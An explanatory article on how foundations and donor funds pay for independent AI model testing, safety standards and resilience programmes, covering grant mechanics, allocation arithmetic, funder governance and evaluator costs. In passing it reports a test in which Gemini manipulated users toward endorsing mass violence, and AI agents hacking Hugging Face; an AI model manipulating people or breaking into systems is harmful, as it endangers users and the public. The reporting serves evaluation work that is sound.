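# Philanthropic funding of independent AI testing, safety standards and resilience programmes

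## What is funded, who pays, and how a grant works

Philanthropic funding of AI safety is money that foundations, donor funds and other non-profit bodies give to reduce the harm AI systems might do. Some of it supports research on making the systems themselves behave safely. Some pays for outside tests of AI models, written safety standards, and programmes that protect society when a model's own safeguards fail. The companies that build the models (developers) also test them, and several governments run testing institutes, but philanthropic money goes mostly to organisations outside both groups. The amounts are growing fast, partly because fortunes made in the AI industry have begun to reach foundations.

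### Testing, standards and resilience

Independent testing, also called third-party evaluation, is the examination of an AI model or its safeguards by a body the developer does not own or direct. These bodies are called evaluators, and well-known ones include METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. For example, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested whether models will talk people into harmful beliefs. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, then put $500,000 towards FAR.AI's next set of tests.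 It has an interest in presenting the work favourably, but a drop of that size in a named product is a concrete result.

What an evaluator can find depends on the models, versions without safeguards, internal documents, staff time and free computing that a developer provides. A grant pays for salaries and equipment, but it cannot make a developer provide this access.

A safety standard is a written set of requirements or methods against which someone can check a model, a developer or an evaluator. It can be as simple as a format for recording test results. The same model often gets different scores on the same benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) because testers do not record the conditions under which they ran it. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members, wrote a common format for recording results, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted it. Founders Pledge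 gave $63,000 for a public dashboard that will show results in this format. The format does not set a limit on how dangerous a model may be before its developer must hold it back, which is much harder to agree on.

Resilience is society's ability to prevent, detect and recover from harm involving AI, regardless of any one developer's safeguards. For example, air filters in a school slow the spread of an engineered germ whichever AI model, if any, helped to design it. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists indoor air cleaning among the defences that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, wants to support. It draws a comparison with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires and breakers, a testing body (Underwriters Laboratories) and a written standard (the National Electrical Code).

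Zaremba puts all of these under the word "resilience", so the OpenAI Foundation's programme of that name includes model testing and standards as well as germs, cyberattacks and children's use of AI. A headline figure from the Foundation for "AI resilience" therefore covers more than ordinary resilience measures such as air filters.

### Why markets and governments leave a gap

A company will pay for a test that helps it fix or sell a product, but it has less reason to pay for one whose results go to everyone, including its critics and competitors. Economists call something a public good when everyone can use it once it exists and nobody can easily charge for it. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue in *Public Data for Health* that some very valuable medical datasets may never be created because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. The same reasoning applies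 fairly directly to a shared format for test results. Resilience has a similar problem. Zaremba points out that large companies can buy strong cyberdefences for themselves, while poorer organisations that society also relies on cannot.

In an interview with the news site Semafor, Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, was asked whether safety infrastructure such as Redwood Research, a non-profit research group, would exist without philanthropy. He said that this particular infrastructure clearly would not (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and code. Redwood was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach.

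Berger is not neutral, since Redwood's success is also his organisation's success. He also did not claim that companies would never pay for outside analysis. The Hugging Face case supports a narrower claim: developers can suddenly need analysts after an accident, when it is too late to start training them, so someone has to keep analysts employed until then. I think more persuasive arguments for philanthropy rest on this claim.

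Governments do some of this work themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI test models before release, though developers take part voluntarily, and the EU's AI Office gained binding powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. A US executive order of 2 June directs agencies to check such models for hacking ability before release, with up to 30 days of early access. But Berger told Smith that the government institutes have had a hard time keeping staff, and Founders Pledge describes them as small teams that need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. Berger argues that philanthropy can build up expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire the people who have it. That may be right, but a well-funded non-profit can also draw staff away from government institutes, because both compete for the same few specialists.

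Berger also argues more generally that markets serve paying customers and elected governments serve majorities, so philanthropy is for causes that have a strong ethical argument but neither customers nor a majority behind them. AI safety fitted that description very well ten years ago. It fits less well now that presidents sign orders about it, and the case for philanthropic money today rests more on the shortage of staff and on speed. An obvious objection is that donors can ignore the majority, and nobody can vote them out if they are wrong.

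### The kinds of funder

The simplest kind of funder spends one family's fortune. Examples are Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and the Hewlett Foundation, whose money came from a founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a typical grant in this field, in which researchers at the University of Virginia will examine whether models' benchmark scores track what people can do in a biology laboratory. A family foundation can move quickly and back unusual ideas, but it can also lose interest.

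A multi-donor body collects money from several donors and employs staff to find uses for it. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, was built around the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna and now seeks other donors as well. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the money it directed in 2025, more than twice the previous year's figure. Roughly four-fifths still came from Moskovitz and Tuna. On a smaller scale, Founders Pledge made five AI grants in the first half of 2026, totalling about $1.16 million, of which its community of donors gave $200,000 directly.

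The OpenAI Foundation is a rarer type of funder, one that owns part of an AI company. It also controls the company, and the two boards share almost all their members, as the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) explains. This gives the foundation a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal stake that could bias its judgement.

The AI Safety Fund pools money from AI developers and philanthropists. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 through their association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its philanthropic backers were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Meridian said in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum has managed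 the fund directly since then.

Government grants are a useful comparison because taxpayers fund them and a public body is accountable for them. The UK's AI Security Institute announced £8.5 million in May 2024 for research on "systemic" safety, which is close to resilience. In July 2025 it opened the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, but that project also had private and philanthropic backers, including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and Schmidt Sciences.

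Developer-linked money is funding from an AI company, a foundation holding its shares, or people made wealthy by it. The OpenAI Foundation and corporate contributions to the AI Safety Fund both qualify. Coefficient is becoming a mixed case. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and reports that it is expected to be one of the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. Berger rejects the idea that it is an "Anthropic Foundation". When asked how large it might become, he said he had basically no idea, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

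### Pledged, awarded and paid

A pledge is a public promise to spend, usually with no recipient named. An award is a decision to give a stated sum to a named recipient. A payment is money that has reached the recipient's account, and a large award often arrives in instalments over several years. Most figures that funders publish are pledges or awards, and the gap between a pledge and a payment can be very large.

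| Funder | Sum | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2025 | All its causes, including global health and animal welfare | Directed to recipients (Berger) |
| Coefficient Giving | $2 billion in 2026 | All its causes | Forecast in September 2026 (Smith) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Pledged |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in a year | Disease, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes | Planned |
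| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | AI resilience | Nearing award when Zaremba wrote |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Safety research and testing | Total funding since late 2023 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million | Eleven projects | Awarded (Frontier Model Forum) |

The OpenAI Foundation's three figures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, explains that the $1 billion includes early spending from the $25 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would pay out the $25 billion. These announcements also give no split between disease and resilience. The $130 million is the figure most relevant to testing and standards, and is about 0.5 per cent of the $25 billion.

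In a smaller programme, the OpenAI Foundation committed $50 million for community groups in 2026, with applications to open on 15 June (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*). By 1 October, it had chosen 163 recipients for the full amount (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend around $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Both the total and the spending rate are guesses about what newly rich people will do. Donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend gifts later, and US law sets no deadline for emptying one.

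### From first contact to renewal

A funder first has to choose its areas, often by looking for neglectedness, which means how little money and effort a problem already receives compared with its size. It then has to find grantees, and one way is an open call. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, received more than 100, and chose 11, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and FAR.AI. The average award was a little under $500,000. An open call can turn up groups the funder has never heard of, but it also wastes a lot of work by applicants who get nothing, about nine in ten in this case.

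Alternatively, the funder's staff can look for grantees themselves. This is faster, which matters when a deadline is close. For example, Founders Pledge gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month effort to produce measures of manipulation before the EU AI Office's powers began in August. However, staff tend to find people they already know.

A grant officer then investigates the group by reading its earlier work, talking to people who have used it, reviewing the budget and asking what would happen without the money. If the group evaluates AI systems, the officer also needs to know what access developers have promised and whether any of them pays the group. Under US tax law, a private foundation that gives to an organisation other than a public charity must generally investigate the recipient first, sign a written agreement with it and collect reports on the spending.

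The grant agreement sets out how much the recipient gets, when, and what for. A restricted grant may be spent only on a named activity, while an unrestricted grant, often called "general support", may be spent as the recipient chooses. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists both kinds from Coefficient on its *Funders* page. Coefficient gave it $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres in March 2026, $600,000 for computing in July, and $22.7 million in general support in October.

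Restricted grants suit a donor who wants one particular thing, and they make failure easier to see, because the donor can check whether the tracker exists. But they also mean the funder picks the question. An evaluator that depends on restricted grants may have nobody free to look at a worrying new model that appears halfway through the year, and it may struggle to pay for rent, lawyers and security. General support solves those problems but requires more trust from the donor, because the group could spend a year on something useless without breaking any promise.

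The recipient of a restricted grant reports on the named activity and its costs, while the recipient of an unrestricted grant usually describes its whole year, and the funder judges the organisation as a whole. In both cases, counting the tests run is much easier than telling whether they made any model safer, so a documented change such as Google's is very useful to everyone involved.

A funder has the most influence when it decides whether to renew a grant, even if the grant is unrestricted. Coefficient has given to Epoch AI nine times since June 2022, for a total of about $47.8 million, over nine-tenths of it for general support. The other donations on Epoch's list that have a stated amount total roughly $2.2 million, so about 95 per cent of the itemised money comes from Coefficient. Epoch also has contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, whose value it does not include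 in the list, and it asks for full editorial independence over what it publishes. But its staff would know that Coefficient decides on the next grant even if no grant agreement mentioned Epoch's conclusions.

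## Choosing which problems to fund

Before it looks at any applicant, a funder has to divide its limited money among problems such as model testing, germ detection and research on teenagers and chatbots. Funders usually compare problems on a few criteria, but their choices also depend on guesses about things nobody has measured, how much money they expect to have later, and whom they ask for advice.

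### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which it defined under its old name in *Glossary of Terms*. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness depends particularly on what other major philanthropists already do. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress.

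Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a project that later became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a mathematical version. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money, gives it as three fractions:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
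- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentages cancel. Suppose that solving 1 per cent of a problem is worth $50 million to society and takes a 10 per cent increase in resources. If others spend $20 million a year on it, an extra $1 million is a 5 per cent increase, which solves half a per cent of the problem and does $25 million of good. If others spend $200 million, the same $1 million does only $2.5 million of good.

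This assumes that early money goes to the best opportunities and later money to worse ones, which is often but not always true. A laboratory that tests whether models help novices grow viruses needs a minimum budget before it can do anything, so the first dollar may achieve less than the millionth. Neglect can also be a bad sign. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Coefficient's co-founder Cari Tuna warns that people may neglect a problem because it is hard to make progress on. She therefore looks for a credible plan and people with the right expertise before treating neglect as an opportunity.

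### How a funder might divide $100 million

To see how the criteria work together, suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among independent testing, biosecurity and child safety. Spending x million dollars on an area where others already spend n million creates value of a·ln(1 + x/n), where a combines the area's importance and tractability, and n measures how crowded it is. The logarithm (ln) makes each further dollar worth less than the last.

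The funder guesses that a is 6 for testing, 10 for biosecurity and 4 for child safety. Others spend $50 million on testing, $200 million on biosecurity and $20 million on child safety. Biosecurity therefore matters most by a wide margin.

The value of the next million dollars in an area is roughly a/(n + x). Before the funder has spent anything, that is 4/20 = 0.20 for child safety, 6/50 = 0.12 for testing and 10/200 = 0.05 for biosecurity, so the first money should go to child safety. After about $13 million, the next million there is worth no more than the first million in testing, and the funder should then split its money so that the next million stays equally valuable in both areas. The money runs out when testing has received $52 million and child safety $48 million. The next million would then be worth about 0.059 in either area (6/102 in testing and 4/68 in child safety). Biosecurity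 gets nothing because the first million there would still be worth only 0.05.

Small changes to the guesses give quite different answers:

| What the funder assumes | Testing | Child safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original guesses | $52m | $48m | $0 |
| Biosecurity's a is 15 instead of 10 | $39m | $39m | $22m |
| Others spend $100m on biosecurity, not $200m | $31m | $34m | $35m |
| The funder has $200m to spend | $91m | $74m | $35m |

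Biosecurity starts to receive money once its value of *a* rises above about 11.8, only 18 per cent more than the original guess. Nobody can estimate the danger of an engineered pandemic that precisely, and two experts can easily differ by a factor of ten.

Other funders' spending seems easier to measure, but someone still has to decide which spending counts. If half of the $200 million goes to ordinary flu outbreaks and does little against engineered germs, the funder should count only $100 million, and biosecurity goes from nothing to the largest share. These figures also go out of date quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety and related work more than doubled in 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026. A smaller funder that relied on a 2024 survey of the field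 would now think testing is far more neglected than it is.

However, getting the split somewhat wrong loses little value. If biosecurity's a is really 15 and the funder gives it nothing, the funder loses only about 2 per cent of the value it could have created. If a is 30, the loss grows to 29 per cent. Giving biosecurity $22 million as a precaution loses about 4 per cent if the original guess was right, but reduces the loss from 29 per cent to 15 if a is 30. When the guesses are this poor, it therefore makes sense to put some money into every area that could plausibly be very important, even if the formula allocates nothing to one of them.

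### The minimum bar for a grant

In the example, the funder should refuse any grant worth less than 0.059 per million dollars, because it can do better elsewhere. Coefficient calls a threshold of this kind its "bar". With $200 million, the threshold drops to about 0.043. A richer funder accepts worse grants because it has already made the best ones.

Coefficient Giving sets a numerical bar for global health grants. It values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a charity that saves one for $100 returns 1,000 times its cost, or "1,000x". In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026), it announced that the bar would fall from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. This raises the most a grant can spend per healthy year saved from about $50 to about $100.

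The main reason was that Coefficient expects much more money later, from Good Ventures and other donors. If those donors will soon pay for the best remaining projects, Coefficient should pay for more of them now, while saving a life is still cheap. Charities also need time to hire and plan for bigger budgets. Another reason was that advanced AI might make the world so much richer that people need less health aid. Coefficient warns that its forecast depends on some extremely volatile assets and that the money may never arrive.

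Coefficient also wants its bar to be about equal to GiveWell's. If one funder were funding 1,000x projects while the other turned down 1,500x projects, moving money from the first to the second would save more lives at no extra cost. Testing and child safety were held to the same bar in the example for the same reason.

None of this changed the bar for AI safety or biosecurity, which Coefficient sets differently, as Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. In November 2022, the organisation paused most new grants in these areas while it decided how selective to become. A fall in Meta's share price had shrunk the main donors' fortune, and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had removed another big funder.

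Its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by the FTX funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Separately, they worked out how much they could spend each year without using up the capital too soon. With a 5 per cent return, spending about 8 per cent of the starting capital a year would exhaust it in 20 years, and 5.5 per cent would exhaust it in 50. They then divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. With what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", they agreed to fund anything as good as tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under some conditions. By dollar value, about 40 per cent of the organisation's recent grants would have met the tier 4 standard, and about 70 per cent the tier 5 standard.

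Karnofsky thought that estimating the value of each dollar would be better in theory, but he had seen several attempts, and none had produced advice he trusted more than his informal methods. A grant to an AI tester therefore had to look as good as certain earlier grants that staff remembered, with no numerical bar like the $100 per healthy year used for health grants. Because the organisation did not publish its ranking of grants, outsiders cannot check this standard, although they can redo the arithmetic behind the health bar.

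The organisation deliberately puts significant resources behind each moral outlook it finds highly plausible, a practice it calls worldview diversification. The division between health and AI therefore did not come from a ranking either. For planning purposes, Karnofsky assumed that AI, biosecurity and related causes would get 30 to 50 per cent of all the money. Worldview diversification is a sensible response to the kind of uncertainty in the example, but it means the three criteria do not determine the biggest decision, which is how to divide money between health and AI.

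Staff time now also limits funding. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post from Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that each new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. In the comments, a writer who has evaluated grants part-time for another funder said he could name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient's side replied that such groups might want money from other donors, might have uses for it that did not meet the funding bar, or might be waiting for someone to review their application. An AI testing organisation that gets no grant therefore cannot tell whether Coefficient has a low opinion of its work or has not yet reviewed it.

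### Giving the decision to several people

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn. It recommends grants but does not pay them itself. It recruits temporary evaluators, called recommenders, rather than building up a permanent staff, and uses software to combine their opinions. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with 12 recommenders, of whom six worked on a main track, three on a "freedom" track and three on a "fairness" track.

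Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do. In past rounds they set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, based on how much he wants to rely on each. Software then allocates the money in steps of $1,000. Each step goes to the recommender with the highest current value on Tallinn's curves, and then to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. Everyone can read the others' notes, argue, and revise their curves before the end. Tallinn can adjust the amounts at the last stage.

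A group can therefore get a large grant because one person is enthusiastic, even if everyone else is indifferent. The results for 2025 show how much the tracks disagreed:

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $754,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
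| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |

The "average of all" column comes from an artificial thirteenth recommender, whose curves are the average of the real recommenders' curves. Averaging helps groups that many recommenders like moderately. FAR.AI received almost three-quarters of its money through this column. Two of the six main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In past rounds, recommenders could not fund groups in which they had a conflict of interest, which probably explains part of the institute's gap.

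This procedure is good for unusual ideas that a committee would reject, but the person most excited about a group may be the one who has most overestimated it. The curves also give applicants who know how they work a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose a recommender thinks a group's first dollar is worth 10 points and that the value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. After the group has received $100,000, its next dollar is worth 5 points. If the group had persuaded the recommender that it could use $400,000, that dollar would be worth 7.5 points and the group would move ahead of others in the queue.

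Tallinn still makes most of the decisions about which areas to fund. For the 2026 round he issued guidance on his priorities, and the organisers planned $10–20 million for the main track and $2–4 million each for freedom, fairness, climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. These budgets are loose. In 2025 the three freedom recommenders had an expected budget of $2–4 million but directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the six on the main track. The choice of recommenders, and how much Tallinn trusted each one, mattered more than the published budgets.

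The recommenders' curves also show how they would have allocated more money than Tallinn provided. The organisers publish this too, in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), so that other donors can see which groups the recommenders would have funded next.

### The OpenAI Foundation's list

In March 2026 Taylor listed three areas for the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme: children and youth, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. He said that concerns about impact were already apparent in these areas and that early work could make a real difference. By early June Zaremba had added cybersecurity and described all four areas as combining "large, near-term risks and immediate impact".

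In the OpenAI Foundation's test, "large" is close to Coefficient's criterion of importance, and "immediate impact" is something like tractability. The test has no equivalent of neglectedness, but includes whether the risk is near. A funder using Coefficient's criteria would move away from an area as others put more money into it, while one using the Foundation's test would have no reason to leave until the danger had passed. The Foundation's test also counts against slow work, such as research that will take twenty years to be useful.

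Zaremba gives a separate reason for each area:

- **Biosecurity:** AI could make it easier to design harmful germs. Because nobody knows which germ an attacker would choose, the Foundation prefers defences that work against any of them.
- **Cybersecurity:** Models can now do work that used to need specialised teams, for attackers as well as defenders, and poorer organisations will struggle to keep up.
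- **Model safety:** AI companies already spend heavily on this, but society also needs independent institutions to check their models.
- **Young people:** They take up new technology early, and parents and schools are making decisions about AI with little evidence.

Two of these reasons rely on neglect without naming it. The case for cybersecurity concerns organisations that cannot pay for it, and the case for model safety concerns independent work that companies' own spending does not cover. The case for model safety also extends well beyond the near term, since Zaremba says the problem becomes more important as AI approaches and eventually passes human intelligence. So the published test does not fully explain the list.

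Zaremba also does not say why cybersecurity was missing in March and present by June. The most likely explanation is that models became much better at hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If this is why the Foundation added cybersecurity, it responded quickly to new evidence, but a funder looking for problems before they became obvious would have started sooner.

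The OpenAI Foundation wants to use the familiar criteria for individual grants. Its job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, asks for someone who ranks opportunities by "impact, tractability, and neglectedness" and acts on the ranking. The officer will look for gaps that other funders have left and recommend grants to the Foundation's board.

In 2025 OpenAI also set up a temporary Nonprofit Commission to advise it on its philanthropy, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. According to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), its advice was not binding. The Commission recommended that OpenAI give its non-profit significantly more resources and consult communities extensively about how AI affects them. Taylor credits it with one programme, the fund for community groups, and mentions talks with unions, small business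 owners and others about the jobs programme. Neither he nor Zaremba reports any public consultation about the four resilience areas. The Foundation's leaders seem to have chosen those areas themselves, while the public seems to have had more say in the community programme, which has much less funding than was pledged for disease and resilience.

### Who gave donors the right to choose?

The OpenAI Foundation's board, Tallinn and Coefficient's main donors all decide which dangers to spend money on without asking voters. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, and Coefficient's Alexander Berger have argued about this for some 15 years. They debated it again at an event in July 2026, recorded in Asterisk magazine's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Asterisk disclosed that it receives money from Coefficient.

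Reich defines big philanthropy as the direction of private assets toward public influence. That makes it a form of power, which people in a democracy should examine closely instead of thanking whoever holds it. He tells a story about Bill Gates, who watched a documentary while using an exercise machine, liked the school curriculum it described, and decided to try it in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about education while exercising, but lacks the money to act on them. Taxpayers also help pay for donors' choices, because gifts reduce donors' taxes.

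He would keep large foundations. He thinks they are valuable when they pay for long experiments that companies and elected politicians would not attempt, collect evidence about the results, and then ask the public to adopt what worked. The donor's role is to petition the government, and a legislature can refuse.

Berger came to philanthropy by asking what he owed to other people, and he sees a billionaire's gift as broadly the same kind of act as a small one. He thinks that demanding a public justification for every gift leaves people too little room to act on their own idea of the good. His stronger argument is that even a perfectly run democracy would neglect some causes that have neither customers nor a majority behind them. For example, the people who would benefit most from a malaria vaccine do not vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. Farm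 animals cannot vote at all, and people who would move to a city if it built more housing do not yet vote there.

Reich accepted that his theory does not transfer easily to global giving, because there is no world government to petition, but he rejected self-expression as a justification. He said that having strong moral views does not entitle a person to tax subsidies and very little accountability for acting on them. Berger himself thinks the American tax rules favour the rich, and gave the example of donors who give away shares that have risen in value without paying tax on the gain.

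The two arguments favour different areas. A child safety programme can easily show that the public wants it, because parents, schools and politicians already worry about children and chatbots. For the same reason, it has a weaker claim to be helping people whom politics ignores. Berger's argument fits the prevention of engineered pandemics better, because they would kill people in countries with no say over American AI companies and harm future generations. Even so, most of the people at risk from a dangerous model can vote somewhere. If their governments have not acted, that may be because voters do not understand the risk, or because they understand it but care more about something else. Berger's argument is good in the first case and much weaker in the second, and donors are not impartial judges of which case applies.

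Reich's answer seems more useful for testing and standards. A donor can pay several groups to try out ways of examining models, and a government body can then adopt the method that works, as CAISI did with the common format for recording results. Public officials have the final say before anyone has to comply. The moderator, Clara Collier, drew out a limit of his answer by asking about donors who pay to reform government itself, and Reich agreed that the danger grows as philanthropists move closer to public policy. It is greatest where the government lacks its own experts, because officials then depend on donor-funded specialists to judge whether a donor-funded method works.

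Tuna sees this lack of accountability as an advantage. She told Stanford PACS that governments must justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders, while philanthropists face fewer such constraints and can take more risks. She added that this means constantly making decisions they cannot yet fully defend. Her organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, when few others took it seriously. A vote would probably not have produced that decision.

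### Checking the choice afterwards

A funder that voters cannot correct has to find its own mistakes, which is easier in some areas than in others. GiveWell can check whether people received the bed nets it paid for by comparing its purchases with household health surveys in the same countries. Funders of pandemic prevention cannot check their results this way, because no survey can count pandemics that did not happen.

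Coefficient uses what it calls hits-based giving for riskier work. Berger told the Asterisk audience that perhaps 1 per cent of such grants might produce nearly all the value, as in venture capital. Staff therefore look for the big successes and examine them much as a journalist would, and do not expect every project to deliver what it promised. Reich agreed that funders should not demand measurable results within a year, because that would end the long experiments he values. But he also thought Coefficient might have drifted too far from measurement, and that estimates about the distant future were largely guesswork. Both points are fair. A funder that accepts 99 failures in 100 can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices.

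Written forecasts are a partial remedy. Open Philanthropy's glossary gives the example of a grantmaker who records 70 per cent confidence that a recipient will reach a milestone within a year. Someone can later check whether about 70 per cent of predictions made at that confidence came true. This tests whether the staff understand the groups they fund, but not whether they should have funded a different problem.

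The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets trusted individuals approve quick "speculation grants" before its recommenders finish their work, and it publishes both amounts, so the two can be compared. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when the recommenders settled on $289,000. The Secure AI Project had been awarded $520,000, and the recommenders settled on $383,000. Across the whole round, early grants exceeded the final recommendations by only $0.59 million, out of about $35 million. Quick decisions rarely led to overspending, which is mildly encouraging for Coefficient, where a typical AI grant now needs only one person's approval besides the investigator's. But both amounts were decided before the funded work was finished, so the comparison doesn't show whether the money did any good.

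Outsiders could help funders choose if funders published more of their assessments. When Karnofsky described the tiers, one reader asked him to release the full list so that other donors could fill gaps and critics could point out errors. Another replied that people would treat a low tier as a verdict on the whole organisation. Several recipients offered to let their own tiers be published. Three years later, a commenter on the recruiting post asked for a public account of what had gone wrong with Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI.

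Funders more rarely admit that they misjudged a whole area, but Tuna has done so. Her organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019, then waited for more research and moved slowly. Lead permanently damages children's brains, so the organisation cannot undo the harm from the delay. The mistake was at least possible to see, because doctors can measure lead in blood. A funder that wrongly gave biosecurity nothing, like the one in the example, might not find out until there was a pandemic.

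## Deciding who should pay the testers

A funder that wants more independent testing has to decide whether donations should pay for it. Developers can afford the tests and learn from them, so a charity could let developers pay. But an evaluator has a reason to please a client that pays its salaries. METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and several others have published rules about whose money they take, and the rules differ considerably.

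### What testing costs

Staff are probably the largest expense. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, and had raised $7.5 million. The $13 million target works out at about $464,000 per employee per year, including overheads.

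Evaluators are expensive because developers want to hire the same people. Kahn notes that companies often lure away the few specialists who could audit them. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. It explained in a 2025 fundraising appeal that developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how they trained them. METR therefore needs staff who could otherwise work at those companies, and rising pay there limits how many it can hire.

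METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, which would pay for about eleven people at AVERI's rate. The $548,000 that METR received in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round would cover about a tenth of the amount for one line of work.

Some tests also need a comparison with human experts, because a model's score means little without knowing how well people do on the same questions. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how a group of experts performs on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists in a real laboratory can ask their colleagues, so a model that beats one virologist working alone may still do worse than a team. The grant is roughly what AVERI budgets for one employee for a month. Checking scores against laboratory work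 costs far more: the Hewlett Foundation's grant for such research was $3.4 million.

The cost of computing is harder to estimate. Coefficient's $600,000 grant to Epoch AI gives one figure, but developers often let evaluators use their models free of charge, so an evaluator's budget can understate the cost of testing.

### METR and the case for donations

METR is funded by donations and has never accepted money from an AI company. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, several wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative raised about $38 million for METR's joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

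METR argues that independent money lets it follow the most promising research and helps keep its results accurate. METR's *Why donate?* cites a randomised trial that a developer would have had little reason to order. The trial found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Gifts made through METR's main donation site are unrestricted.

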